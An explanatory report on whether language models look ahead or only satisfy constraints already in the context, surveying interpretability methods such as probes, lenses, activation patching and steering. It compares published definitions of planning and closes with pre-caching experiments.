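# Do neural networks look ahead, or only satisfy constraints already in the context?

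## How can a network that emits one token at a time deal with the future?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a small piece of text) at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far. Yet the tokens it chooses often fit something that comes only later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", which makes sense after the first line and rhymes with it.

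The network may have used lookahead, forming an internal representation of "rabbit" before it wrote the line and using it to help select "hunger" and "starving". Or it may have used backward constraint satisfaction, in which each word only has to suit the words already written. A carrot and a grab lead easily to hunger, hunger leads to starving, and after "a starving" the network needed a noun that made sense and sounded like "grab it". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Anthropic's researchers initially expected this kind of improvisation but came to believe that the network looks ahead.

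Both explanations predict the same words in the couplet, so researchers look inside the network to tell them apart. Rhyme is also not an especially demanding test. *What's the plan?* (2026), a comparison of rhyming across language models, points out that limited planning capacities are enough to rhyme fairly well, and that earlier poetry generators managed it with quite simple tools.

### One token per run

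The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks, line breaks. (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note.) In each run the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Networks that work this way are autoregressive, and the probability they give to a whole text is a product of one-step predictions:

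$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The formula doesn't rule out that such a network can deal with the future. It fixes what goes into each prediction and what comes out, but not what the network computes in between. A good estimate for "starving" might well involve a guess at how the line will end.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is an activation, $h_{\ell,i}$. Leaving aside some rescaling, each layer updates it by addition:

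$$h_{\ell+1,i}=h_{\ell,i}+a_{\ell,i}+m_{\ell,i}$$

Here $a_{\ell,i}$ is what the layer's attention part fetches from other positions, and $m_{\ell,i}$ is what its multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes from position $i$ alone. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector works as a running memory, which researchers call the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares it to addressable computer memory that attention can write to and read from. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token.

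We can picture this computation as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) displays Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, this way, with 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each cell. Attention in a language model is causal, meaning that a position can read from itself and earlier positions but not from later ones. Editing a cell can therefore change only the cells above it, in its own column or in columns to its right.

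In the couplet, the cells at the line break stay the same however many words follow, and every later position can read them. If the network represents "rabbit" in advance, it has to do so at a position that already exists, such as the line break, and later positions have to fetch it from there. Backward constraint satisfaction also works by reading earlier positions. The last position before the rhyme can use attention to fetch the sound of "grab it" from the first line, even if "rabbit" isn't stored anywhere. The two explanations differ on whether an earlier position had already stored "rabbit".

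### Reading the activations

A probe is a small model trained to read a fact out of a network's activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had language models complete couplets with opening lines like "She felt a sudden sense of fright". They saved the activations $h$ at the line break and trained a probe on 1,000 examples to predict the rhyme word that the model would go on to write. The probe was one of the simplest kinds, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, with $W$ and $b$ learned.

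When a probe succeeds on examples outside its training set, the activations contain information that can be used to work out the answer. The probe may be doing some of that work itself, though, so it needs a baseline. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it predicted the network's future moves far worse than the probe on the activations did. Even with a baseline, a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. Ma and Rui point out that this could apply to their own result, because if the line break attends strongly to "fright", it will pick up the rhyme sound whether or not anything later uses it from that position.

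The logit lens, which requires no training, converts a vector from the middle of the network into token scores, using the conversion that normally happens only after the last layer. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about OpenAI's GPT-2, and found that the middle layers often held a decent guess at the next token, which later layers refined. But the lens can miss information that the network has. In one of the post's examples, a passage began "Sometimes, when people say plasma" and later repeated the phrase. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, yet the lens ranked the word low until the very last layers, so the network must have been carrying it in some form that the lens could not decode.

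For questions about lookahead the logit lens has a further drawback, in that it translates a vector into a guess about the *next* token, whereas a planned word belongs further on. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), corrects for this. It measures how a small change to a vector at layer $\ell$ changes the final-layer vectors at the same position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand texts:

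$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ before converting it into scores, which gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. On questions like "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Zahedi and colleagues could read the state's name at the city's own token from about layer 7 with the Jacobian lens, but only from layer 22 with the logit lens. The Jacobian lens covers only words that are single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also measures an average tendency, so the model won't necessarily output a listed word in a given text.

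### Changing the activations

To test whether a network uses the information a probe or lens can read, researchers change that information and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of saving one activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserting it at the same place in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation contained enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer.

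Zahedi and colleagues copied the city token's cell from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. This changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25 on. Copying the last token's cell had no effect up to layer 24 and changed the answer after that. So the relevant information moves from the city token to the last token around layer 25.

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, and because it overwrites a whole vector, it shows where information matters but not what that information is. To identify it, Zahedi and colleagues exchanged only the part of the vector that the Jacobian lens reads as the state. They found that the network worked out the capital from the state at the city token, although "Texas" was just as readable at the last token. The exchange produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs at the city token, but in at most 8% at the last token.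 On the Dallas question, putting in California at the last token made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento".

Ablation removes an activation, usually by setting it to zero. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identified 59 channels in another Sokoban network's memory that seemed to hold future moves. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The groups differ in size, but erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%. An ablation can show that a network depends on something, though a crude one may do damage simply by putting the network in a state that never arose in training. Taufeeque and colleagues reduced this risk by letting the network refill the erased channels from the current board.

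Steering adds a vector to an activation, $h'=h+\alpha v$, to push the network towards some concept. When Anthropic's researchers injected "green" while Claude was starting the second line of the carrot couplet, the line ended in "green". This is good evidence that the network can turn such a vector into a suitable line. Steering cannot establish whether the network produces such vectors unprompted, and the doubt grows with the size of the push. To make Claude give synonyms where the prompt asked for antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their natural strength. A useful control is to push equally hard in a random direction, which never redirected the answer in the Dallas experiments.

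### Features and circuits

Individual neurons are poor units for any of this, because one neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder gets round the problem by imitating an MLP with a much wider layer in which nearly every entry is zero at any moment:

$$z=f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat m=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training makes $\hat m$ match the MLP's real output while keeping $z$ sparse. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. A sparse autoencoder is similar, but it reconstructs its own input.

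In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen-3 the words "Someone who handles financial records is". Features for "accountant" were already active at "is", and the model continued with "an". Setting features like these to zero made "an" less likely. Hanna and Ameisen could also trace how the features influenced the output by computing how much each feature directly raises or lowers every other one. The resulting graph, pruned to its important parts, is called a circuit.

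A circuit describes a replacement network built from transcoders, so it is a hypothesis about the original network. Lindsey and colleagues, whose replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku used 30 million features, therefore tested their circuits by intervening in Claude itself. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it misses any feature that works by changing those patterns, as happened with a French prompt about antonyms.

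### Four kinds of network

Much of the evidence about lookahead comes from networks that play games, and these differ from language models in ways that matter.

| Network | Input | What a position can read | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Text so far | Itself and earlier tokens | Next token | Predicting text |
| Othello-GPT | Moves so far | Itself and earlier moves | Next move | Predicting move sequences |
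| Leela | Whole current board | All 64 squares | One move | Imitating an earlier version's search |
| Sokoban agents | Current board and stored memory | Mostly nearby squares, further with each layer | One move | Reward for solving puzzles |

Othello-GPT is the most similar to a language model. It is an autoregressive transformer whose tokens are moves in the board game Othello, and it has to infer the state of the board from those moves. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a network with an explicit search through continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. This network takes in a board position and outputs one move in a single pass. The Sokoban agents are recurrent, meaning that they carry a memory from each move to the next, and their three layers run three times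 before every move.

Leela has one position for each of the 64 squares, so the square where a piece will land two moves from now already has a position in the network. Its attention is bidirectional, so information about a later move can pass to the square of an earlier one. A language model has no position for "rabbit" until it has emitted the word, so a finding that Leela stores future moves on their own squares has no direct counterpart in text.

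Unlike Leela, which gets one pass per position, the Sokoban agents can keep a plan in memory and go on improving it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the stored plan came closer to the eventual moves with each internal repetition, and Taufeeque and colleagues cite a 4.7% gain in puzzles solved when such a network receives the first board ten times before it has to act. A language model can run again only by emitting another token.

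Game-playing networks and language models are also trained differently. A Sokoban agent that pushes a box into a corner may make its puzzle unsolvable and so lose the reward many moves later. Leela learned from the results of a search that had looked ahead. A language model learns to predict text, and it is much less obvious how strongly that favours representing a particular word eight tokens early. Jenner and colleagues call their result an existence proof, allow that chess may favour lookahead unusually strongly, and draw no immediate conclusions about language models.

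Findings about lookahead may not generalize even from one language model to another. Ma and Rui could decode the upcoming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested, but patching those activations changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B.

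## What exactly separates looking ahead from satisfying constraints?

Any network that predicts text accurately will behave as if it had considered the future, whatever it computes inside. This follows from the rules of probability. Let $c$ be the context, $x$ the next token and $z$ some word that comes later. Then

$$P(x\mid c)=\sum_z P(z\mid c)\,P(x\mid c,z)$$

The right-hand side takes each possible later word, multiplies its probability by the probability of the next token given that word, and adds up the results.

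Take "Someone who handles financial records is", which might continue with "a" or "an", and let $z$ be the job title that the sentence ends up giving. With some invented numbers, the sum looks like this:

| Job title $z$ | $P(z\mid c)$ | $P(\text{an}\mid c,z)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.570 |
| bookkeeper | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| auditor | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.680 |

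(The third column allows for "a qualified accountant" and "an experienced bookkeeper".)

An accurate predictor therefore gives "an" a probability of 0.68. A network could compute this by representing the three titles and weighing them. It could also have learned from many similar sentences that "an" comes next about 68% of the time, without representing any title. $z$ doesn't appear on the left-hand side, and a plain table of counts would give the same number.

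The noun that follows the article doesn't separate looking ahead from satisfying constraints either. Once the network has written "an", the probability of "accountant" rises from 0.60 to 0.57/0.68, or about 0.84, and that of "bookkeeper" falls to about 0.02. A network that chose the article first and then a noun to fit it would write "an accountant" just as often as one that chose the noun first.

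*Anticipation in LLMs*, a forum post from the time of GPT-4, makes a similar argument about verse. In a GPT-3 poem about an angry turtle, "he's still kind and true" rhymes with "he'll be friends with you". The second line seems to prepare for "you", since it addresses the reader from the start and few other rhymes for "true" would fit after "with". GPT-3 could have learned this pattern from the poetry in its training data, where a line that follows one ending in "true" is more likely than most to end in "you", and so more likely to contain the words that usually lead up to "you". The post imagines training a network on poems that lack the second word of every rhyming pair. After a line ending in "true", that network might still write the words that usually lead up to "you", even though it had never seen how those lines end.

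The human poets presumably did look ahead, but a network can learn the results of their planning without learning to plan. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) mentions doing this on purpose, by building a model that scores whole sequences and then training an autoregressive network to imitate it. The paper calls this "compiling system 2 into system 1", after psychologists' terms for slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking. Leela also learned by imitating a search, so its strong moves alone don't show that it looks ahead.

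A model's output can be better evidence about lookahead when learned habits can't solve the task. The forum post gave GPT-4 three functions, where $f$ squares a number, $g$ adds 2 and $h$ triples it, and asked for a combination that turns 4 into 50. The answer is $g(h(f(4)))$, so the first function to write is the last one to apply. GPT-4 wrote $f(g(h(x)))$, which turns 4 into 196, and it calculated that value correctly when asked. It evidently hadn't worked out the inner values before it wrote $f$. Reliable success on new puzzles like this would be decent evidence of lookahead, but ordinary prose and verse seldom provide such a test. For those, we need to find out whether the network's activations represent $z$ and whether the choice of $x$ depends on that representation.

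### From local fit to search

"Looking ahead" can mean several things, some much more demanding than others. The table applies six of them to the second line of the carrot couplet, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", starting with the least demanding.

| Step | What happens in the couplet | What an edit should show |
|---|---|---|
| Local compatibility | Each word suits the few words before it | Changing "grab it" makes no difference to the ending |
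| Late retrieval of a constraint | Just before the last word, attention fetches the sound of "grab it" | Changing the fetched sound changes only the last word |
| Early goal | The activations at the line break represent "rabbit", and this causes the last word | Removing "rabbit" there changes the last word but none of the words before it |
| Goal that shapes earlier words | The same representation also makes "like a" more likely | Removing "rabbit" changes the middle of the line too |
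| Sequence of future states | The activations represent several coming words in order | Replacing one of them changes the others to match |
| Comparison of sequences | The network works out a line for "rabbit" and a line for "habit" and keeps the better one | Making one line worse sends the network to the other |

Late retrieval can explain rhyme, but local compatibility can't, because a network that didn't use "grab it" would rhyme with it only by luck. Hanna and Ameisen traced late retrieval in a Qwen-3 model that rhymed "stayed" with "laid". Features that mark the approach of a line's end made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve its sound.

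Both of these are backward constraint satisfaction. Lookahead in the strict sense requires the future to affect the present choice, so it begins where a goal shapes the words before it. A goal that is represented early but affects only its own word falls between the two explanations. For example, a network that stores "rabbit" at the line break and uses it only for the last word represents a particular future outcome, but that representation doesn't influence the earlier words "hunger" and "starving". Researchers call it forward planning when an early representation causes its own word, and backward planning when the represented word also shapes the words that lead up to it.

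A constraint is hard to distinguish from a goal when the goal is only a sound. Suppose a feature for "-ight" is active after "She felt a sudden sense of fright". It may represent how the next line will end, or it may represent the word "fright", which the network has just read. It might also shape the middle of the next line without representing any future word, as "true" can lead to a line that suits "you". Particular words allow a clearer test. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so if suppressing the network's representation of "rabbit" yields a line built to end in "habit", the represented word has changed while the constraint has stayed the same.

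A network might also choose words that leave many endings possible, without settling on one. *Anticipation in LLMs* says that language models could be very good at choosing words that are easy to continue from, with no foresight about how they will continue. When writing a rhyming line, a network could learn to avoid phrases that few rhyming words could complete. Programs that solve constraint problems often do something similar when they check that every open slot still has at least one permissible value. Though this skill is subtler than the name suggests, this report still counts it as backward constraint satisfaction because the network represents no particular outcome.

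The clearest possible examples of the last two steps come from games. Sokoban agents hold a sequence of moves in memory, and a chess network might likewise represent a sequence of several moves. Comparing several such sequences before choosing one is search. Lindsey and colleagues found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break and describe Claude as considering multiple alternatives. That wording is fair for two candidate words, but it doesn't establish search, because any language model ends each run with many candidates for the next token, each with its own probability. Search would require Claude to work out the line that each rhyme leads to and choose between the rhymes on that basis.

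Even a network that receives possible continuations may not use them as intended. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* describes such networks, which outperformed ordinary transformers that had more parameters on several tasks. According to the paper, though, the benefit on some tasks may come from the extra computation rather than from the content of the continuations.

### Plans stored once and plans recomputed at every step

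A network that looks ahead could settle on "rabbit" at the line break and have every later position fetch the word from there. Or it could start afresh at each position, work out a likely ending from the text so far, use it to choose one token, and then do the same again. Let $c$ be the first line, $x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}$ the words of the second line so far, and $z_t$ the ending that the network represents when it chooses $x_t$:

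$$\text{stored: } z_t=f(c)\qquad\qquad \text{recomputed: } z_t=f(c,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Stored plans and recomputed plans are both lookahead, since in both cases a represented ending affects the present choice. They differ when the sampled text is unexpected. If the sampling program picks "a powerful" where "like a" was more likely, a network that recomputes its plan can switch straight to "habit". A network that stored a plan for "rabbit" will keep steering the line towards an ending that no longer fits, unless it also stored an alternative. The drawback of recomputing is that the network must derive the ending in its lower layers and still have enough layers left to use it.

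The distinction matters most for interpreting negative results. An edit at the line break can destroy a plan stored there, but it may not affect a plan that the network recomputes, because the next position can read "grab it" again. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, where patching the line break had almost no effect, Ma and Rui found that patching the rhyme word worked at every layer, so later positions evidently kept reading that word directly. This rules out a plan stored at the line break in those models, but they could be either fetching the rhyme late or repeatedly working out an ending.

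The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied relies on the moves it has stored. Erasing them hurt its performance, even though the network could rebuild them from the current board.

A network can also mix the two. In Gemma-2-9B, *What's the plan?* found two attention heads (the parallel units in a layer's attention component) that attend to the end of the first line from every position in the second. The information they retrieve has a large effect only at some positions, usually late in the line, and the MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn it into predictions of particular words. So the rhyme sound stays at the end of the first line, while the network computes which words to use as it generates the second.

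### Four published definitions

Hanna and Ameisen say that a network plans a word $t$ if it meets two conditions. It must have a representation of $t$ that causes it to output $t$ at least two tokens later, and this representation must also cause it to output a context that licenses $t$, meaning words that make $t$ likely or grammatical. An earlier workshop version of the study, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, calls this a "stringent definition". It excludes cases where a network represents a later word but the representation doesn't shape the words before it. It sets no minimum distance beyond the two tokens, so choosing "an" to fit "accountant" counts as planning, as does building a whole line around "rabbit".

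Licensing is the difficult part to test because the same context can make several words more likely. In the invented numbers above, writing "an" raises the probability of "accountant" from 0.60 to 0.84, but it raises "auditor" by the same factor, from 0.10 to 0.14. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether a context licenses one word or many. For couplets, they instead steered a model towards a new rhyme and checked whether the words it then wrote made that rhyme easier to reach than the original words did.

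*What's the plan?* uses the terms forward and backward planning more loosely. In forward planning, the network creates representations at earlier positions that encode properties of later "goal tokens". In backward planning, it uses those representations to generate the tokens in between. Only *successful* planning requires that the representations help cause the goal tokens and that the tokens in between make the goal more likely. The word "properties" is deliberately broad, so the representations can encode just a rhyme sound, even if the network hasn't picked a word.

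To measure whether the middle of a line leads to its ending, the study takes a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removes the last word and the couplet's first line, and has the model fill in the missing word. If the model tends to pick a word with the original rhyme, the middle of the line evidently leads to that rhyme. All 23 models did this more often than chance, which the study counts as evidence of successful backward planning. On its own, this measure counts too much as planning, because a line whose wording leads to "you" would pass even if the network had written it purely out of habit. The study's steering experiments are better evidence because they link the middle words to something in the activations.

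The definition that comes closest to a recipe is from Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. It applies to a single feature $f$ at layer $l$ and position $t$, and to a later token $y_m$. The feature has to pass two tests:

- **Future-token encoding.** Let $W_l[f]$ be the direction that the feature adds to the activations. Converted into token scores with the logit lens, it must place $y_m$ among the top $K$ tokens.
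- **Precursor influence.** Subtracting $\alpha W_l[f]$ at that position and regenerating the text must change the next token, change at least one token between there and $y_m$, and remove $y_m$ from the output.

A feature that encodes $y_m$ but matters only immediately before $y_m$ appears counts as improvisation. Nainani and colleagues draw no conclusion if the edit turns the output into nonsense, or if $y_m$ already occurs in the prompt, since the network may just be attending to it there.

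The recipe works at any distance and doesn't require training a probe for each task. But the goal has to be a particular token, so the recipe may miss a planned rhyme sound or topic. Some features passed both tests although only one of their top ten tokens was a later word and the rest seemed unrelated to the task. Precursor influence also doesn't test licensing, because it requires the words in between to change but doesn't require the original words to have favoured $y_m$. An edit that merely sends the sentence in another direction would meet all three requirements.

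Ma and Rui offer a weak definition and a strict one, both based on where in the network the information is found. Under the weak definition, an activation is a planning-compatible representation if a probe can read the coming rhyme word from it substantially better than from other positions. Under the strict definition, it is a causally active planning site if replacing it with the activation from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. The weak definition excludes a plan that the network recomputes equally well at every position, because the probe would then do no better at one position than at another. The strict definition doesn't require any word before the rhyme to change, so it corresponds at most to forward planning.

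Taken literally, the strict definition also admits backward constraint satisfaction. In one of Ma and Rui's examples, the first line ends in "dark", and they replace that word's activation at layer 0 with the one for "night". The model then rhymes with "night", ending on "a strange and eerie light", so "dark" counts as a planning site. But an edit that early is almost the same as typing "night" into the prompt, so the site need only hold a word the network has already read. The definition is much more informative at the line break, where any information about the rhyme must have come from somewhere else.

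### Hard cases

The table shows whether each case counts as planning under each definition. For Ma and Rui, it extends the strict definition from rhymes to other tokens.

| Case | Hanna and Ameisen | *What’s the plan?* (successful planning) | Nainani and colleagues | Ma and Rui |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that always emits the same token | No | No | No verdict | No |
| A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 | No | Depends on "encode" | No | Yes |
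| A rhyme fetched late from the first line | No | No | No: improvisation | Yes, at the rhyme word |
| "The capital of Texas is Austin" | No: forward planning only | No | No: improvisation | Yes |
| "Benjamin Franklin", represented as one unit | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the feature favours "Franklin" | Yes |

Hanna and Ameisen use the first two cases to argue that reading a future token out of the activations isn't enough to show planning. If a model only ever emits one token, a probe can predict its whole future, but the model has nothing to plan. Similarly, a model that counts by twos only ever adds two, but once it has reached 4, a probe can learn to predict 6, 8 or 10, since each follows from 4 by simple arithmetic.

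Counting also causes problems for tests that intervene on activations. If we replace the activation for "4" with one from a run that has reached 14, the model will continue with 16, 18, 20. The edit changes tokens several steps away, as patching a planning site should, but it does so through the tokens the model emits along the way. If we edit the "4" but keep "6, 8" in the text, the next number is 10 again. In contrast, editing a rhyme stored at the line break can still change the last word when the middle of the line stays fixed. Hanna and Ameisen's definition excludes counting because it requires a representation of the later token itself, and a representation of 4 isn't a representation of 10. *What's the plan?* is less clear. The 4 determines the 10, and 6 and 8 make 10 more likely, so whether counting qualifies as planning depends on how strictly one reads "encode".

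The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference between forward and backward planning. A network may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the token in between, "is", can be predicted without knowing the capital, so the network has prepared a later word without adjusting the one before it. Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning without backward planning. Nainani and colleagues' procedure would label it improvisation, and Ma and Rui would count the "Texas" position as a causally active site. Two studies could therefore get the same measurements and reach different conclusions about whether the network plans.

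All four definitions probably admit one case that hardly seems to count as looking ahead. *Anticipation in LLMs* suggests that a network may represent a name like "Benjamin Franklin" as a single unit and then output it piece by piece. That representation causes both "Benjamin" and "Franklin", and "Benjamin" also makes "Franklin" likely. The post calls this a very limited sort of anticipation. One could say the same of "an accountant" if the network treats the phrase as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply to this objection that their models also prepare the verb in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is a much less plausible unit.

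### Three meanings of "backward"

In backward constraint satisfaction, "backward" means that the network attends to earlier text, as when it attends to "grab it" at the word "starving". In backward planning, it means that a later word influences the words before it, as when "rabbit" makes "like a" more likely. In backward chaining, an older term from symbolic AI, it refers to the order of inference, which begins at the goal of a path or proof problem and works back towards the start.

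*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) found backward chaining in a network that had learned to find paths through a tree. The prompt lists the tree's connections and names the goal. The network first gathers the two ends of each connection at a single position. It then moves up from the goal one level per layer. If the path runs from A through B and D to G, it moves from G to D and then to B, and this identifies B as the first step from A. A network with $L$ layers can climb $L-1$ connections this way. For longer paths, it also chains backward from several other nodes in parallel, producing partial paths that can still reveal the right next step.

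This network looks ahead, though it might seem to be only satisfying constraints because it reads the goal and every connection from its context. To choose B, it first represents D, a node it will output only later. This is a fairly demanding kind of lookahead, since the network represents a sequence of future states.

Lindsey and colleagues also apply the term "backward chaining" to the carrot couplet. In that example, "rabbit" influences the words before it, which is backward planning, but they report no chain of inferences from the end of the line to its beginning. The term better suits another of their examples, in which Claude had a target answer to a calculation and worked back to find an intermediate value that would produce it.

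## Why do hidden states predict later tokens, and does that show planning?

A language model's hidden states, also called activations, usually contain some information about tokens beyond the next one. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of this information could be extracted from GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The researchers tried to predict "York" from a single hidden state at "in".

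Their simplest method was a linear probe, trained on 100,000 positions from a large text collection called the Pile. Their best method copied the activation onto the end of an unrelated prompt and let GPT-J continue from there. The prompt was ten vectors that they trained to bring out information about later tokens. This method predicted the token after next correctly more than 48% of the time. A bigram baseline, which uses only counts of which token follows which, was correct 20.1% of the time.

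With the trained prompt, though, GPT-J received the word "New" as well as the activation from "in" when it had to predict "York". The linear probes had only the activation, and they were right about 25% of the time at layer 14, where the trained prompt did best. Pal and colleagues also used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The trained prompt got the following token right 95% of the time when GPT-J was over 90% confident of the next one, but only 26% of the time when GPT-J was less than 30% confident.

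Ma and Rui trained linear probes on hidden states from general text as a control for their rhyme experiments. The probes' accuracy fell steadily as the target token moved further ahead, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than a baseline that uses only how common each token is. The probes had just 1,000 training examples for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, so more training data might have improved their accuracy.

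### Predicting properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for information about text much further ahead. They trained small one-hidden-layer networks as probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything, and tried to predict six properties of the response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
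- the animal that would appear in a story
- the multiple-choice option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

The probes beat chance on all six properties in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also worked on prompts from other datasets, though less accurately. Within each model family, larger models gave better results. The probes also predicted length far better than the models' own estimates, which in the base models had almost no correlation with the real length.

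Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan part of the response as soon as they read the prompt. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because understanding the prompt is enough to predict many of these properties. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" needs a longer answer than a question about a date, and a harder maths problem usually takes more steps. Whether a model answers a medical question correctly depends partly on how obscure the question is, so a probe could predict a mistake that the model hasn't planned. A better baseline would be a probe on a plain representation of the prompt, like the raw-board probe in the Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues.

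Dong and colleagues take the change in the probes' accuracy from layer to layer as a sign of learned computation rather than simple correlations in the input. That may be right, but judging how hard a question is also takes computation. They also found that accuracy starts high, drops in the middle of a response and recovers towards the end, which they interpret as planning, then local word choice, then refinement. But they used probes trained on the prompt's activations throughout the response, so the drop could just mean that the model stores the same information differently once it has begun to write.

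Hanna and Ameisen object that most such work looks for evidence of a goal rather than of reasoning towards it, and they tested whether the decoded information even determines the goal. They repeated the animal experiment, asking models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. With four animals to choose from, the probe had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first of Llama-3-8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at the prompt's last token, in all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time. In most cases the animal didn't change.

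This is good evidence that the last token's activations don't determine the animal. It doesn't rule out a representation elsewhere in the prompt, or one that the model recomputes from the story as it writes. The generic words before the animal give Hanna and Ameisen another reason to doubt that the models plan here. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but plenty of animals are small and curious. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) treats evidence on whether one can decode a coming story event separately from evidence on whether steering changes the story's events.

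### How training on the next token can reward work for later ones

A network trained only to predict the next token can still store information about later ones, because training adds up the errors from every position in a text. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, which is high when the network gave the correct next token a low probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the total loss, using the gradient, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter.

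The network applies the same parameters at every position, but it helps to imagine a separate copy $\theta_i$ for each position $i$. Attention lets position $j$ read from any earlier position, so $\ell_j$ depends on all the copies up to $\theta_j$. The gradient of the total loss is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_{i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{i}\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The first sum improves what each position computes for its own prediction, while the second improves what it computes for later predictions. At the line break in the carrot couplet, for example, knowing that the line will end in "rabbit" hardly helps predict the next token, "His". But if a stored "rabbit" would help with prediction several words later, the second sum still pushes the network to compute it at the line break.

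*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) uses this to distinguish two explanations of why activations predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position that is useless for the next token but useful later, because the second sum rewards doing so. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. "Madison Square Garden" could be breadcrumbs, since a network that represents New York in order to write "New" has already computed most of what it needs to write "York".

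To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues remove the second sum. In this myopic training, later positions can still read earlier activations, but their losses can't change how the network computes those activations. If a myopic network predicts text as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the two networks.

### Pre-caching in a synthetic task and in real text

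Wu and colleagues first built a task that a small network can hardly solve without pre-caching. At each position $n$ the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)x_n$$

When the switch is off, the network only has to copy its input. When it is on, the network has to add up the sines of the previous ten inputs, which is much easier if each position has already computed the sine of its own input.

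Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to do this. After the first layer, a linear probe could read $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$, but not the sines of earlier inputs. The probe couldn't have computed the sine itself, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear correlation. With $p=0.3$, the ordinary network's normalised loss was 0.003. The myopic network's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always outputting zero. Ordinary networks pre-cached even at $p=0.01$, where about nine in ten of the stored sines are never needed.

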